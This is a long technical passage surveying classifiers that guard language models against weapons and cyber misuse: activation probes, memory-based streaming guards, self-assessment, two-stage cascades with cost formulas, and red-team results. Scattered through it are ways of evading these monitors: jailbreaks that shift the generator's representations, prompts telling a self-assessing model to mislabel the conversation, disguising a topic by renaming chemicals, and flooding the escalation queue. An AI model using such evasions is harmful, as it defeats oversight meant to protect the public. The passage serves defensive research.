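Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on Claude Sonnet 4, using probabilities from a full classifier fine-tuned from the same model as labels. Probes trained on ordinary yes-or-no labels performed similarly. Using more than about a quarter of the available data did not improve the probe.

The test set contained about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers set each guard's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations. At that setting, the best probe missed about 1.4% of successful attacks. It did better than an external guard about a third the size of Claude Haiku 4.5 and almost as well as one built from Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

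In an ablation study, a probe trained without smoothing or weighting let through the most attacks. Adding either one helped, and using both worked best. The probe also performed worse when it read fewer layers.

These results come from recorded attacks, so attackers could not adapt to the probe. A flag at any point also counted as a successful defence, even if most of the harmful text came before it. The 1.4% therefore measures detection, and the amount of text that users would have received is unknown. The next section describes Anthropic's later test of the design under live attack, with a probe that screens all traffic and a larger classifier that checks suspicious exchanges.

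### A few harmful tokens in a long prompt

An earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, compared several classifiers that reuse the generator's computation. Cunningham and colleagues trained them all on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for information about biological weapons. The classifiers were given only prompts, not answers. The table compares them with separately trained language models of different sizes. It lists compute as a share of the generator's, and some values are only illustrative because the real ones depend on confidential details.

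| Method | Extra computation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average of all tokens | 0.1% | Below a separate guard that costs 0.6% |
| Probe with a running average | 0.1% | Between guards that cost 2% and 9% |
| Probe after an added question | 3% | About the same as the running average |
| Final layer retrained as a classifier | 4.25% | Similar to a guard that costs 25% |

The probe on the average of all tokens does badly because a long prompt may contain only a few harmful words. Suppose that 20 of 2,000 tokens have a logit of +5 and the rest have −3. The average is −2.92, which corresponds to a probability of about 5%. The second method converts each logit to a probability, applies a running average with α = 0.5, and keeps the highest value. It reaches 93% after four harmful tokens.

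The third method adds text to the end of the prompt asking whether the prompt contains dangerous biological information, then reads the activations at the last added token. It needs more compute because the generator has to process the extra text. The fourth method copies the generator's final layer and trains the copy to write "harmful" or "not". The copy shares all the earlier layers with the generator, but the original final layer still writes the answers, so the generator's behaviour stays the same. Retraining up to 16 layers was not clearly better than retraining one.

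Google DeepMind had the same problem with long prompts. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Anthropic's later probe reads all layers. The researchers wanted to train only on short prompts, because getting comparable results by training on long ones cost more than ten times as much. But probes trained only on short prompts often failed on long ones.

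One common design, the attention probe, takes a weighted average over all tokens and learns which tokens should count most. It flagged too many harmless long prompts. Kramár and colleagues replaced the average with a maximum in a design called MultiMax:

f = Σ_h max_j (v_h · y_j)

A small network first turns the activations of each token j into a shorter vector y_j. The probe has several heads, each with its own weights v_h, which score every token. It takes each head's highest score and adds these together. Twenty harmful tokens therefore count as much in a prompt of 20,000 tokens as in one of 200. Another version averages the scores within windows of ten tokens before taking the maximum, much as Anthropic's probe smooths over 16 tokens.

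Either version could run on an answer as the generator writes it, since the system needs to store only the highest scores so far. But a maximum can never fall as text is added, so the probe has more chances to raise a false alarm on a long safe answer. The study tested only prompts and left answers to future work.

The best probes performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro prompted as classifiers, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Some of the improvement came from training each probe from many random starting points and keeping the best. Google now uses probes based on this work in Gemini.

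Requests involving cyberattacks are hard for any guard to judge, because a request to find a flaw in a server may come from an attacker or from the person who maintains the server. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026*, existing jailbreaks got past every method more than 1% of the time. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the guard.

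### Probes with a memory

Two other designs use larger probes designed to check answers. ShieldHead (2025) attaches a three-layer network with 92 million parameters to the generator's final layer and scores each token from that token's activations.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Kelp*, argue that this is unreliable, because the final activations serve mainly to predict the next word. Their own guard, which they later renamed PlugGuard, has 20 million parameters and keeps a memory of what it has read. For each new token, it updates the memory s by

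s_t = (1 − g_t) · s_{t−1} + g_t · c_t

where c_t is a candidate memory calculated from the new token and the old memory, and g_t is a gate with values between 0 and 1. This resembles the running average in Anthropic's probe, but the guard learns how much each token should count. A gate near 1 replaces the memory when a token gives strong evidence of harm, and a gate near 0 preserves it through filler words. A summary of the prompt provides the starting value.

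The guard also extrapolates the latest change in memory to predict rising risk. In use, however, it adds only 1/2,048 of that change, so the extrapolation can have almost no effect.

Li and colleagues had only one label per answer, so they labelled the first ten tokens as safe and gave the last ten the label of the whole answer. For the tokens between, the loss penalises frequent changes in the score and any fall in the estimated harm. This approach fits an answer that starts harmlessly and turns harmful once. It fits less well when the first sentence is already harmful, as in 91% of the answers in Qwen's timing test, because it trains the guard to treat a harmful opening as safe.

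Li and colleagues built StreamGuardBench to test the guard. It contains about 268,000 prompts and answers from ten generators, five of which also accept images, so each probe can classify answers from the generator it is attached to. Most other benchmarks contain answers from older models or texts by people, so a probe tested on them reads activations for text that its generator did not produce. For prompts from the S-Eval dataset, the labels came from an evaluation that the dataset's creators provided. The language model Kimi-K2 labelled all other answers as harmful or harmless.

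The next table shows F1 on two of the benchmark's prompt sets. "Final token" uses only the guard's last score. "Any token" flags an answer if any token's score crosses the threshold, as in a live stream.

| Version | WildGuard, final token | WildGuard, any token | S-Eval, any token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple probe | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| With memory | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| With the new loss | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.85 |
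| With both (PlugGuard) | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.92 |

On WildGuard, adding memory alone makes the final verdict much better but hardly helps in streaming, where the guard must also avoid false alarms at hundreds of earlier tokens. A guard that does well on finished answers can evidently still be useless for streaming, and this one needs the new loss as well as memory to work there.

In the same test, ShieldHead scored 0.33 on WildGuard and 0.73 on S-Eval when any token could trigger a flag. Li and colleagues ran ShieldHead themselves, so these scores may understate what its developers could achieve. The abstract of *PlugGuard*, the version presented at ICML 2026, reports an F1 gain of 22.80% over earlier streaming guards. *Kelp* had reported 15.61% on a different comparison.

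Some of these comparisons make PlugGuard look better than it is. ShieldHead and two other probes all scored about 0.71 on one of the sets with images and 0.75 on the other. This agreement suggests that they flagged every answer, which would produce these scores if 55% of the answers in the first set and 60% in the second were harmful. PlugGuard scored 0.80 on both sets, only five to nine points better than a guard that blocks everything.

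Training data also explains much of PlugGuard's lead over ready-made guards. On WildGuard, PlugGuard scored 0.83, while Llama Guard 3, with 8 billion parameters, scored 0.56. RoBERTa, a 125-million-parameter text classifier from 2019, scored 0.77. It has no access to the generator's activations, but Li and colleagues presumably trained it on the benchmark's own data. PlugGuard's lead of six or seven points over RoBERTa is therefore a fairer estimate of what the activations and the new design add than its lead over Llama Guard 3.

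PlugGuard adds little enough time that it can run on every token. Writing 1,024 tokens took 23.10 seconds with the guard and 22.68 without it, a difference of about 0.4 milliseconds per token. When Li and colleagues replaced flagged answers with a refusal, the share of harmful answers on WildGuard fell from 16.5% to 2.0%, and the score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, fell only from 7.74 to 7.66. StreamGuardBench does not mark where harm begins, so it can't be used to measure how early the flags came.

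### Reusing the drafting layer

Many recent generators include a small extra layer for speculative decoding. The layer drafts the next few tokens, and the full model then checks them all in one pass. If the guesses are right, the generator produces several tokens in the time it normally needs for one. This technique is unrelated to starting an answer before a prompt check has finished.

The drafting layer has processed the whole text and has its own KV cache, so it can also serve as part of a guard. Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026), in *Speculative Probing*, do this in three steps:

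- When drafting, the layer combines the generator's final activations with a list of numbers that stands for the latest token. The researchers replace that list with one that they have trained for the classification task.
- The layer processes this input and draws on its cache of the earlier text. The researchers can repeat the step up to five times with a new list each time.
- A linear classifier turns the output into a probability.

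Training updates only the added lists and the classifier, leaving the generator and the drafting layer unchanged. In the smallest version for a 9-billion-parameter generator, this means training about 8,200 parameters. The check runs on tokens that the generator has already accepted, and the system deletes its results afterwards, so drafting continues as before.

Access to the cache lets the layer find a detail anywhere in the text. In one experiment, half of the documents, which were up to 2,048 tokens long, contained hidden personal information. A small network that read a single summary of the activations classified 72 of 100 test documents correctly, while MultiMax and Speculative Probing both classified all 100 correctly.

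The safety test used 500 prompts in several languages, half of them unsafe. The table shows the share of prompts each probe classified correctly, with the range for one, two or five added lists.

| Generator | Speculative Probing | MultiMax |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 74.5–76.2% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 76.2–78.2% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.2–78.2% | 77.8% |
| MiniCPM4.1-8B | 64.2–65.8% | 67.0% |

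Two dedicated 8-billion-parameter guards, Qwen3Guard-Gen and Llama Guard 3, scored 74.5% and 67.3%. The probes on Qwen models matched or beat both guards, while those on MiniCPM scored below both. This may be partly because MiniCPM's drafting layer received much less training than Qwen's. But other kinds of probe also did badly on MiniCPM, so the generator itself may be the problem.

The comparison favours the probes because they were trained on 10,000 prompts from the same dataset, while the guards were not. With only 500 test prompts, each result also has a margin of error of nearly four points, about as large as the best probe's lead over Qwen3Guard-Gen. The results are more encouraging on WildGuardMix, a dataset the probes had not trained on. One version of Speculative Probing got 79.0% right there, compared with 69.0% for MultiMax, which had been ahead on the first dataset.

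This safety test used only prompts, most of them shorter than 50 tokens. Zhang and colleagues also tested the method on model-written text, but to detect repetition and branching in the model's reasoning. It is therefore unknown how well Speculative Probing detects harm in finished or unfinished answers. The added computation is unlikely to be an obstacle to checking answers, because a check after every token would add about as much work as one extra layer in the generator, and a check every ten tokens would add a tenth of that.

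### Asking the generator after it has answered

The generator itself can also judge the conversation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a system that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each of Claude's answers, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation. Claude then reports whether the request may be harmful, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation.

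The KV cache already contains the whole conversation, so the generator only has to process the instruction and write a few tokens. If these come to 40 tokens, a 70-billion-parameter generator needs 5.6 trillion operations, or 1.5% of the work in the earlier example. An 8-billion-parameter guard that reads the exchange from the beginning needs 42 trillion. An article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), reports that the added computation is under 2% in real traffic.

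On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The stronger classifier is also a language model, given detailed instructions, so the 78% measures agreement with it, and harm that neither system flags does not count as a miss.

Self-assessment is used for human review and does not block text, because Claude writes its assessment after the user has the whole answer. The error rate would also be too high for blocking. If the measured rates held, in a million conversations of which 100 are harmful, it would flag roughly 10,000 harmless ones along with 78 harmful ones. This is less of a problem for review, because staff can start with the highest priority scores and look for accounts with many flags. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic groups the flags by organisation every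 night.

The same article describes a test in which self-assessment blocked conversations in real time. This reduced the attack success rate only from 79% to 54%, because attackers can learn from a block which wording to change and then try again. They do not get this feedback when the flags stay hidden.

Larger models seem to do this much better. According to the article, Anthropic compared four model sizes at a false-positive rate of 1%, and the share of violations caught rose from about 16% with the smallest to 96% with the largest. The models also recognised kinds of harm that were missing from their training data. For example, models trained without fraud examples still caught 80% to 90% of fraud. A probe usually finds only the kinds of harm it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues at Anthropic say that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that their other methods had missed.

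### A new guard for each generator

A separate guard reads text, so an operator can use it with any generator. A probe is trained on the activations of one model, and the same activation may mean something else in a new version, so the developer has to retrain the probe for each release.

Li and colleagues trained a small probe on 9,000 examples in about an hour, but collecting and labeling answers from the new generator takes longer. They tested whether they could instead train the probe on the new generator's activations as it read answers written by other models. For Qwen3-8B, answers from the related Qwen3-14B worked almost as well as its own, while those from a Llama model worked clearly worse. Mixing answers from several models reduced the gap. A developer could therefore have a usable probe ready when a new model is released and improve it later with the model's own answers.

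Speculative Probing needs thousands of labelled examples for each task, so new kinds of misuse also require new data. Self-assessment may adapt more easily, but it requires training the generator itself. According to 凤凰网, Claude first learns to imitate assessments by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and reinforcement learning then rewards it for correct format, categories and priorities. During the imitation stage, only the assessment counts towards the loss, so Claude does not learn to imitate the harmful conversations it is judging. Such training could still affect the model's ordinary answers. Cunningham and colleagues (2025) avoided this risk by retraining a separate copy of the last layer.

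Probes also require access to the generator's activations. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware has this access, but one that sends prompts to a commercial API normally receives only text, so it has to rely on the provider's probes or use a separate guard.

### A guard inside the model under attack

A separate guard and the generator can fail independently, but a guard that reuses the generator's computation loses some of that independence. Cunningham and colleagues warned in 2025 that probes might be easier to defeat than separate classifiers in a direct attack, partly because probes are part of the model being attacked. An attacker who finds wording that changes how the generator represents a request may get past both its safety training and the probe.

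Self-assessment is more vulnerable to jailbreaks, because the jailbreak is still in the conversation when Claude assesses it. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, a post on a personal blog, objects that the method relies on a model to notice a deception that has just fooled it. An attacker could also include instructions for the assessment, such as telling Claude to describe the conversation as a chemistry lesson. O'Shei expects companies to combine self-assessment with outside controls that a prompt cannot influence.

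Reading the generator's activations may also work better than reading its text when a user writes in a cipher. The generator has to decode the message to answer it, so its activations may represent the meaning even when a smaller guard can't decode the text. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model can use that model's understanding of the text, while an 8-billion-parameter guard has to rely on its own.

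The best evidence on independence comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who compared how a probe and two external guards, one of them built from Haiku 4.5, ranked the same jailbreak attempts. All three had learned from the same kind of data, but the probe and the Haiku 4.5 guard agreed less in their rankings than the two external guards did. The probe and the Haiku 4.5 guard therefore each caught some attacks that the other missed. Averaging their logits stopped more attacks than using either alone or combining the two external guards.

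## Passing suspicious answers from a cheap classifier to an expensive one

A probe and a separate guard catch more attacks together than either does alone, but running the guard on every exchange takes a lot of compute. A cascade avoids most of this. Its first stage uses little compute to score every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a more demanding second stage, which decides whether to refuse.

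Operators can tolerate far more false alarms from a first stage that escalates flagged answers than from one that refuses them. Suppose 100 of a million answers are harmful, and the first stage flags 10% of the million. Refusing every flagged answer would block nearly 100,000 harmless ones. If the first stage escalates them instead, the users wait briefly while the second stage reads the exchange. A second stage that wrongly flags 0.5% of the safe answers it sees would then refuse about 500 of them. The operator can therefore set the first stage's threshold low enough to catch almost every attack, and a small, rather inaccurate model may be good enough for that stage.

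### What a cascade costs

Let c1 be the cost of running the first stage on one answer, c2 the cost of running the second, and e the share of answers escalated. Every answer incurs c1, and a share e also incurs c2, so the average cost per answer is

C = c1 + e · c2

Cunningham and colleagues calculated compute this way in their 2025 work on reusing the generator's representations. They measured e only on harmless examples because harmful requests are too rare to affect the total.

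Dividing by c2 gives c1/c2 + e, the cascade's compute relative to running the second stage on everything. If the first stage is one third the size of the second and escalates 10% of traffic, the relative compute is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, so escalating less traffic saves little. Even with no escalation, the total would be 0.33. Using a first stage that needs less compute saves much more. A probe needs almost none, so a cascade that starts with one and escalates 5.5% of traffic uses about 0.055, roughly one eighth of the 0.43 above.

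The same formula shows when a slightly better first stage justifies its extra computation. In the 2025 study, the second stage was as large as the generator. In the illustrative figures given earlier, the probe with a running average uses 0.1% of the generator's computation, and the retrained final layer uses 4.25%. With a total budget of 5%, the probe can therefore escalate 4.9% of traffic, but the retrained layer only 0.75%. The probe did best at budgets below 5%, and the retrained layer generally did better at larger ones. With either first stage, the cascade used less than a tenth of the computation of the second stage alone, without a significant loss of accuracy.

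The formula assumes that escalated exchanges are of average length. They are probably longer, since a long conversation gives the first stage more chances to raise an alarm. If they were twice as long as average, the second stage would read 11% of all text instead of 5.5%, and the probe cascade would use twice as much compute.

### The first stage limits what the cascade can catch

The second stage never sees what the first stage clears. If the first stage escalates a share r1 of harmful answers, and the second flags a share r2 of the harmful answers that reach it, the cascade catches

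R = r1 · r2

With r1 at 98% and r2 at 95%, the cascade catches 93.1%. A perfect second stage would raise this to 98% and no further.

This matters most under deliberate attack, because an attack that gets past the weaker stage never reaches the stronger one. Cunningham and colleagues warned in 2025 that even a small loss of quality in the first stage on ordinary test data could give attackers a significant advantage if attacks on that stage are easier to find.

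On fixed test sets, some cascades did slightly better than the second stage alone, even though the first stage was weaker. This is probably because the two stages made different mistakes. Of the answers the second stage would have flagged, the first cleared many safe ones and few harmful ones. But nobody had attacked these cascades directly, and the gain could disappear if someone did.

### Four systems compared

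*Constitutional Classifiers++*, from January 2026, compares two cascades with two systems that run their full guards on all traffic. All four look for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

- The last-generation system follows the 2025 design, with one guard for prompts and another for answers.
- The exchange classifier is a single guard trained from Claude 3.5 Haiku.
- The two-stage cascade uses a guard trained from Claude Haiku 4.5 as its second stage, and a model about a third of that size as its first.
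- The production-grade system replaces that first stage with a linear probe.

In the next table, compute means the extra computation the guards use, scaled so that the last-generation system is 100. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight test questions, each at least half as detailed as an answer from an unguarded model.

| System | Relative compute | Serious vulnerabilities per thousand red-team queries | Number found | Refusals on production traffic |
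|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 0.01871 | 13 in 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.00885 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production grade | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier uses 50% more compute than the last-generation system because a larger model reads the answers. The first cascade then cut compute by a factor of 5.4. Most of this saving came from the updated second-stage model, which alone reduced compute threefold, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Cascading accounts for the remaining factor of 1.8, compared with the 2.3 that the formula predicts. Rounding in the threefold figure could explain most of the difference.

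The step to the production-grade system fits the formula much better. The predicted compute figures, 0.43 and 0.055, differ by a factor of 7.9, as do the table's 27.8% and 3.5%. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add roughly 1% overhead on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. This is plausible, since 3.5% of the original system's 23.7% overhead would be 0.8%.

### How strong the red-team evidence is

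The production-grade system has the lowest vulnerability rate in the table, but that rate is based on only one serious vulnerability. If the system were as weak as the last generation, an average of 3.7 serious vulnerabilities would be found in 198,000 queries, and a difference at least this favourable would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The difference between the two cascades is even weaker evidence, because chance would produce it about half the time.

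The evidence for reading prompts and answers together is better. The last three systems all do this, and testers found eight serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries to them. That is less than half the last-generation rate, and chance would produce such a gap only about 4% of the time. These calculations assume that queries are independent, but they are not, because one skilled tester can find several related attacks.

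The test conditions also changed. The last-generation system guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two guarded Opus 4, and the final one guarded Sonnet 4.5. For the two cascades, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the maximum reward and gave testers practice questions with the grading criteria. These changes probably helped the attackers, so the results may somewhat understate the cascades' robustness.

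In the bounty program, nobody found a single method that got detailed answers to all eight questions from either cascade. Experts working outside the program found universal jailbreaks for the first cascade, using substantial effort and automated tools. About 1,700 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak for the production-grade system. The results support the claim that a cascade can save most of the computation without an obvious loss of protection, but they are too limited to show that the system that uses the least computation is also the strongest.

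### Why the cheapest system refuses more

The production-grade system refused 0.050% of traffic, compared with 0.036% for the first cascade and 0.038% for the exchange classifier. The probe may have caused the higher rate, because it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other guards and strongly affects the final verdict.

But these measurements are not quite comparable. The rates for the earlier systems come from the first week after each went live, while the 0.050% comes from a month-long shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the guards scored real traffic but their verdicts had no effect. A different mix of users or topics could account for a difference of 0.014 percentage points.

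Anthropic describes 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's increase of 0.38 percentage points, which was based on only 19 refusals. Compared with the last-generation system in the table, the drop is 32%.

The first cascade's refusal rate was almost the same as the exchange classifier's. If the cascade's two stages had made independent mistakes, the first would have cleared about 90% of the safe exchanges that the second would have refused, and the refusal rate would have fallen to around 0.004%. The comparison is loose because the second-stage model had also changed, but it suggests that the two stages tend to misclassify the same exchanges. Both were language models trained on the same kind of data.

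### The weighted vote

In the production-grade system, the probe does more than choose which exchanges to escalate. Its score also counts towards the final verdict on each of them:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Both scores are logits. Suppose a question about pesticide poisoning gets +2 from the probe and −4 from the classifier. The combined score is −0.7, a probability of about 33%, compared with 2% from the classifier alone. If the classifier gives +1 instead, the combined score is 1.55, or 82%. With a refusal threshold at zero, a probe score of +2 leads to a refusal unless the classifier's score is below about −2.4.

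Averaging helps because some of the two guards' errors cancel out. If both scores have the same spread s (their standard deviation) and a correlation of ρ, the spread of their equally weighted average is

s · √((1 + ρ) / 2)

When ρ is 1, the guards always err together and averaging changes nothing. The next table is based on invented correlations and the assumption that each guard's scores for harmful answers follow a bell curve centred two standard deviations above the threshold.

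| Guards | Spread of the score | Harmful answers missed |
|---|---|---|
| One guard alone | 1.00 | 2.3% |
| Two guards, correlation 0.9 | 0.97 | 2.0% |
| Two guards, correlation 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.0% |
| Two guards, correlation 0 | 0.71 | 0.2% |

A second guard that nearly duplicates the first therefore adds almost nothing to a vote, however accurate it is. This fits the earlier finding that a probe and a Haiku-based guard made a better pair than two external guards. Cunningham and colleagues tuned the weights for each pair on the test set, which makes every combination look slightly better than it would on new attacks. For the probe and the Haiku-based guard, equal weights did nearly as well as the best weights, so that pair's lead probably doesn't depend on the tuning.

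On recorded attacks, a cascade with the probe as its first stage did better than the Haiku 4.5 guard alone while using a hundredth of the computation. Because the second stage accounts for nearly all of the cascade's computation, the probe must have escalated only about 1% of exchanges at that setting. In production it escalates 5.5%, which takes more computation but leaves some margin against attackers who learn to lower the probe's score.

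The vote applies only to escalated exchanges. When an exchange scores below the escalation threshold, the probe alone determines the outcome, whatever score the classifier would have given.

### OpenAI's topic filter and reasoning monitor

OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first stage looks for a topic rather than signs of an attack. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a fast classifier that checks whether a conversation concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, the conversation goes to a "safety reasoner", a language model trained to sort answers into a written list of threat categories. The system blocks answers in the high-risk categories.

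A student's question about how vaccines work would probably pass Anthropic's probe, but OpenAI's filter would probably escalate it because it is about biology. Recognising a topic is easier than recognising harmful intent, so a small model should catch nearly everything relevant. However, the escalation rate e depends on what people talk about. If 15% of the questions in a coding product concern security, the filter has to escalate at least 15% of all questions, even if none are harmful. The filter also fails if an attacker disguises the topic, for instance by replacing the names of chemicals with names of foods.

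For the two larger GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, OpenAI runs two kinds of topic classifier side by side. One reads the generator's activations, and the other is an updated version of an older classifier. A flag from either is enough to escalate, so the filter misses only what both miss, but it also escalates more often. The smallest model, Luna, has only the older kind.

OpenAI reports recall, the share of harmful examples caught, for the whole two-stage system:

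| Subject | Checking prompts | Checking answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

If "overall" means that either check caught the example, and all three columns cover the same examples, the figures also show how often both checks miss the same example. If their errors were independent, both checks would miss 1.3% of biology examples (12.3% of 10.3%) and 5.1% of cybersecurity examples, but the system missed 5.2% and 19.4% respectively. On this reading of the columns, checking the prompt as well as the answer would have caught less than one percentage point more of the cybersecurity examples than checking the answer alone.

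OpenAI chose difficult examples, including borderline cases from real traffic, so recall on more obvious misuse may well be higher. Recall does not measure the false-positive rate, which matters just as much. These figures also cannot be compared with Anthropic's red-team results, which count successful attacks per query rather than the share of harmful examples caught.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes the same two stages for a more capable model. In an outside test by SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of benign requests, up from 1%. The test counts both evasive answers by the generator and blocks by the monitor as refusals. Since the monitor's design stayed the same, much of the change may come from the generator's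 training.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) separates the model's own refusals from the effect of the safeguards around it more clearly, because it compares versions of the same model with different safeguards. In one of the tests, an early version with the biology classifiers turned off rarely refused the requests, although earlier models had refused them without classifiers. Every version with the full production safeguards always refused them. The safeguards around the model thus made up for an unexpected weakness in the model itself, which OpenAI corrected after SecureBio reported it.

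The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours. Its testers could see the safety reasoner's reasoning and the classifiers' verdicts, which real attackers cannot. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expects further testing to reveal similar ones.

### The stream while the second verdict is pending

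When the first stage flags an answer partway through, the system can keep showing text or pause until the second stage decides. OpenAI uses a pause for higher-risk uses of Sol, Terra and Astra, where classifiers that read the generator's activations can halt the stream while a separate check runs. If the check confirms the harm, the system blocks the answer. Otherwise, the stream resumes.

If the second stage takes half a second and the system escalates 5.5% of answers once each, the average delay across all answers is 27.5 ms, but about one answer in eighteen pauses for the full half second.

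The second stage may need longer than that, because it has not yet read any of the conversation. A guard that runs on all traffic has already read the conversation when the answer begins and stored the results in its KV cache. In the first example, an 8-billion-parameter guard took half a second to read 2,600 tokens. At that speed, an exchange of about 19,900 tokens, the average in Anthropic's 2025 sample, would take 3.8 seconds. An operator could shorten the pause by having the second stage start reading at a lower score than the one that stops the stream, but the extra reading would take as much compute as extra escalation.

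The generator can keep writing during the pause, with the new text hidden. In Anthropic's shadow deployment, the system escalated 5.5% of traffic and refused 0.05%, so it cleared about 99% of escalated exchanges, and the hidden text is nearly always usable. At 80 tokens per second, a 3.8-second check would discard about 300 tokens per refusal, or an average of 0.15 tokens per answer across all traffic. A cleared answer still finishes on time unless the cheap classifier flags it near the end. Tool calls have to wait for the verdict, as they do during a prompt check.

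When the second stage clears an answer, the operator also needs a rule for when to check it again, because the verdict covers only the text so far and the probe's score may still be above the threshold at the next token. Repeated checks can undo much of the cascade's saving in compute. Suppose a 2,000-token prompt gets a 600-token answer that triggers an alarm at token 100. If the second stage checks the answer then and every 50 tokens afterwards, it makes 11 checks. Without a cache, it reads 25,850 tokens, about ten times the length of the exchange. If 5.5% of traffic is escalated and checked this way, the cascade needs about 55% of the compute required to read every exchange once in full, instead of 5.5%. If the second stage keeps its cache after the first check, it reads each token only once and the figure stays at 5.5%.

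The alternative is to hold the rest of the answer and check it once at the end, but in the same example the user would see a frozen screen for more than six seconds.

### When many alarms arrive at once

The cost formula uses an average, but the second stage needs enough hardware for its busiest moments. For example, a service might handle 1,000 answers per second and escalate 5.5% of them, usually 55 per second, to a second stage that can check 80 per second. Random variation rarely pushes the load above 77, so that capacity looks like enough.

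Suppose news of a chemical accident raises the escalated share to 20%. The second stage then receives 200 exchanges per second, and its queue grows by 120 every second. After a minute, 7,200 exchanges are waiting, and a new one waits 90 seconds. When traffic returns to normal, the second stage can run only 25 extra checks per second, so it takes almost five minutes to clear the backlog.

A topic filter is especially prone to this, because every question about the accident concerns chemistry. A first stage trained to recognise attacks should escalate less traffic in response to news, but more during a wave of attacks. If attackers send a tenth of all traffic and the probe flags everything they send, the escalated share rises from 5.5% to about 15%, and the second stage needs 2.7 times as much compute.

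The operator has to decide in advance what happens when the queue for the second classifier is too long. Releasing the waiting answers would encourage attackers to flood the service before sending their real request. Refusing them all would block thousands of harmless users. A compromise is to let the first classifier decide alone for a while, with a higher threshold for refusing an answer than it normally uses for escalating one. It would then wrongly refuse more harmless answers and release more harmful ones than the two classifiers would together. Limiting how many escalations one account can cause would also stop a single attacker from filling the queue, though not a group with many accounts.

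### Setting the two thresholds

Cunningham and colleagues used different data to set the two thresholds in their first cascade. They set the first stage's threshold using attacks, so that this stage would flag the vast majority of examples from internal red-teaming, which led to the 10% escalation rate. They set the second stage's threshold using harmless traffic, so that this stage would flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations if it ran alone.

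An operator with limited hardware could instead start from the share of traffic that the second stage can handle and measure how many attacks the first stage then misses. If it misses too many, the operator needs a better first stage or more capacity, because a stricter second stage can't catch attacks that never reach it.

The cost of computation alone is rarely a good reason to escalate fewer answers. At the Claude 3.5 Haiku price used earlier, reading a 2,600-token exchange costs about a fifth of a cent. Lowering the threshold to escalate another 1% of a million answers would therefore cost about $21, while generating the million answers would cost about $15,000 at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's prices. If 100 of the million answers are harmful and the lower threshold sends two more of them to the second stage, the added cost is about $10 for each. The pauses and the capacity needed for bursts are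 more likely to limit how many answers can be escalated.

Cunningham and colleagues suggested in 2025 that the first stage could sort inputs into clearly harmless, clearly harmful and uncertain, and escalate only the uncertain ones. This would save little in normal operation. If the first stage refused 0.05% of traffic outright, the share of traffic reaching the second stage would fall from 5.5% to 5.45%, and the second stage could no longer correct mistaken refusals. The option makes more sense during a flood of crude attacks, when clearly harmful requests make up a large part of the queue.

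The thresholds also need regular adjustment. Each new generator needs its own probe and threshold, and a change in what users ask can shift the escalation rate even when the model stays the same. A shadow deployment measures the escalation and refusal rates on real traffic before the system refuses anyone, but not how many attacks the first stage misses, because real attacks are rare and the missed ones look like ordinary traffic in the logs. The operator can estimate that number by running the second stage on a random sample of cleared exchanges, but if one answer in 10,000 is harmful, a sample of 100,000 would contain at most about ten harmful answers.

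## Rewriter models that repair a flagged answer

When the last guard in a cascade confirms a flag, the system can try to repair the answer before falling back on a refusal. Suppose someone asks how to get rid of a wasps' nest, and a 500-token answer gives sound advice but also recommends a homemade poison gas. A refusal would discard the whole answer, but a rewriter, a model that turns a flagged answer into an acceptable one, could keep the sound advice and remove the part about the gas.

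Bei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyMem*, describe the whole pipeline:

1. A guard reads the prompt and the answer. If it flags the answer, it also picks out the written policies that the answer most likely violates.
2. The rewriter receives the prompt, the answer and the text of those policies, and writes a new version.
3. The same guard checks the new version, and the user gets it if it passes.
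4. If it fails, the rewriter tries again with an updated list of policies. After a fixed number of failures, the user gets a refusal.

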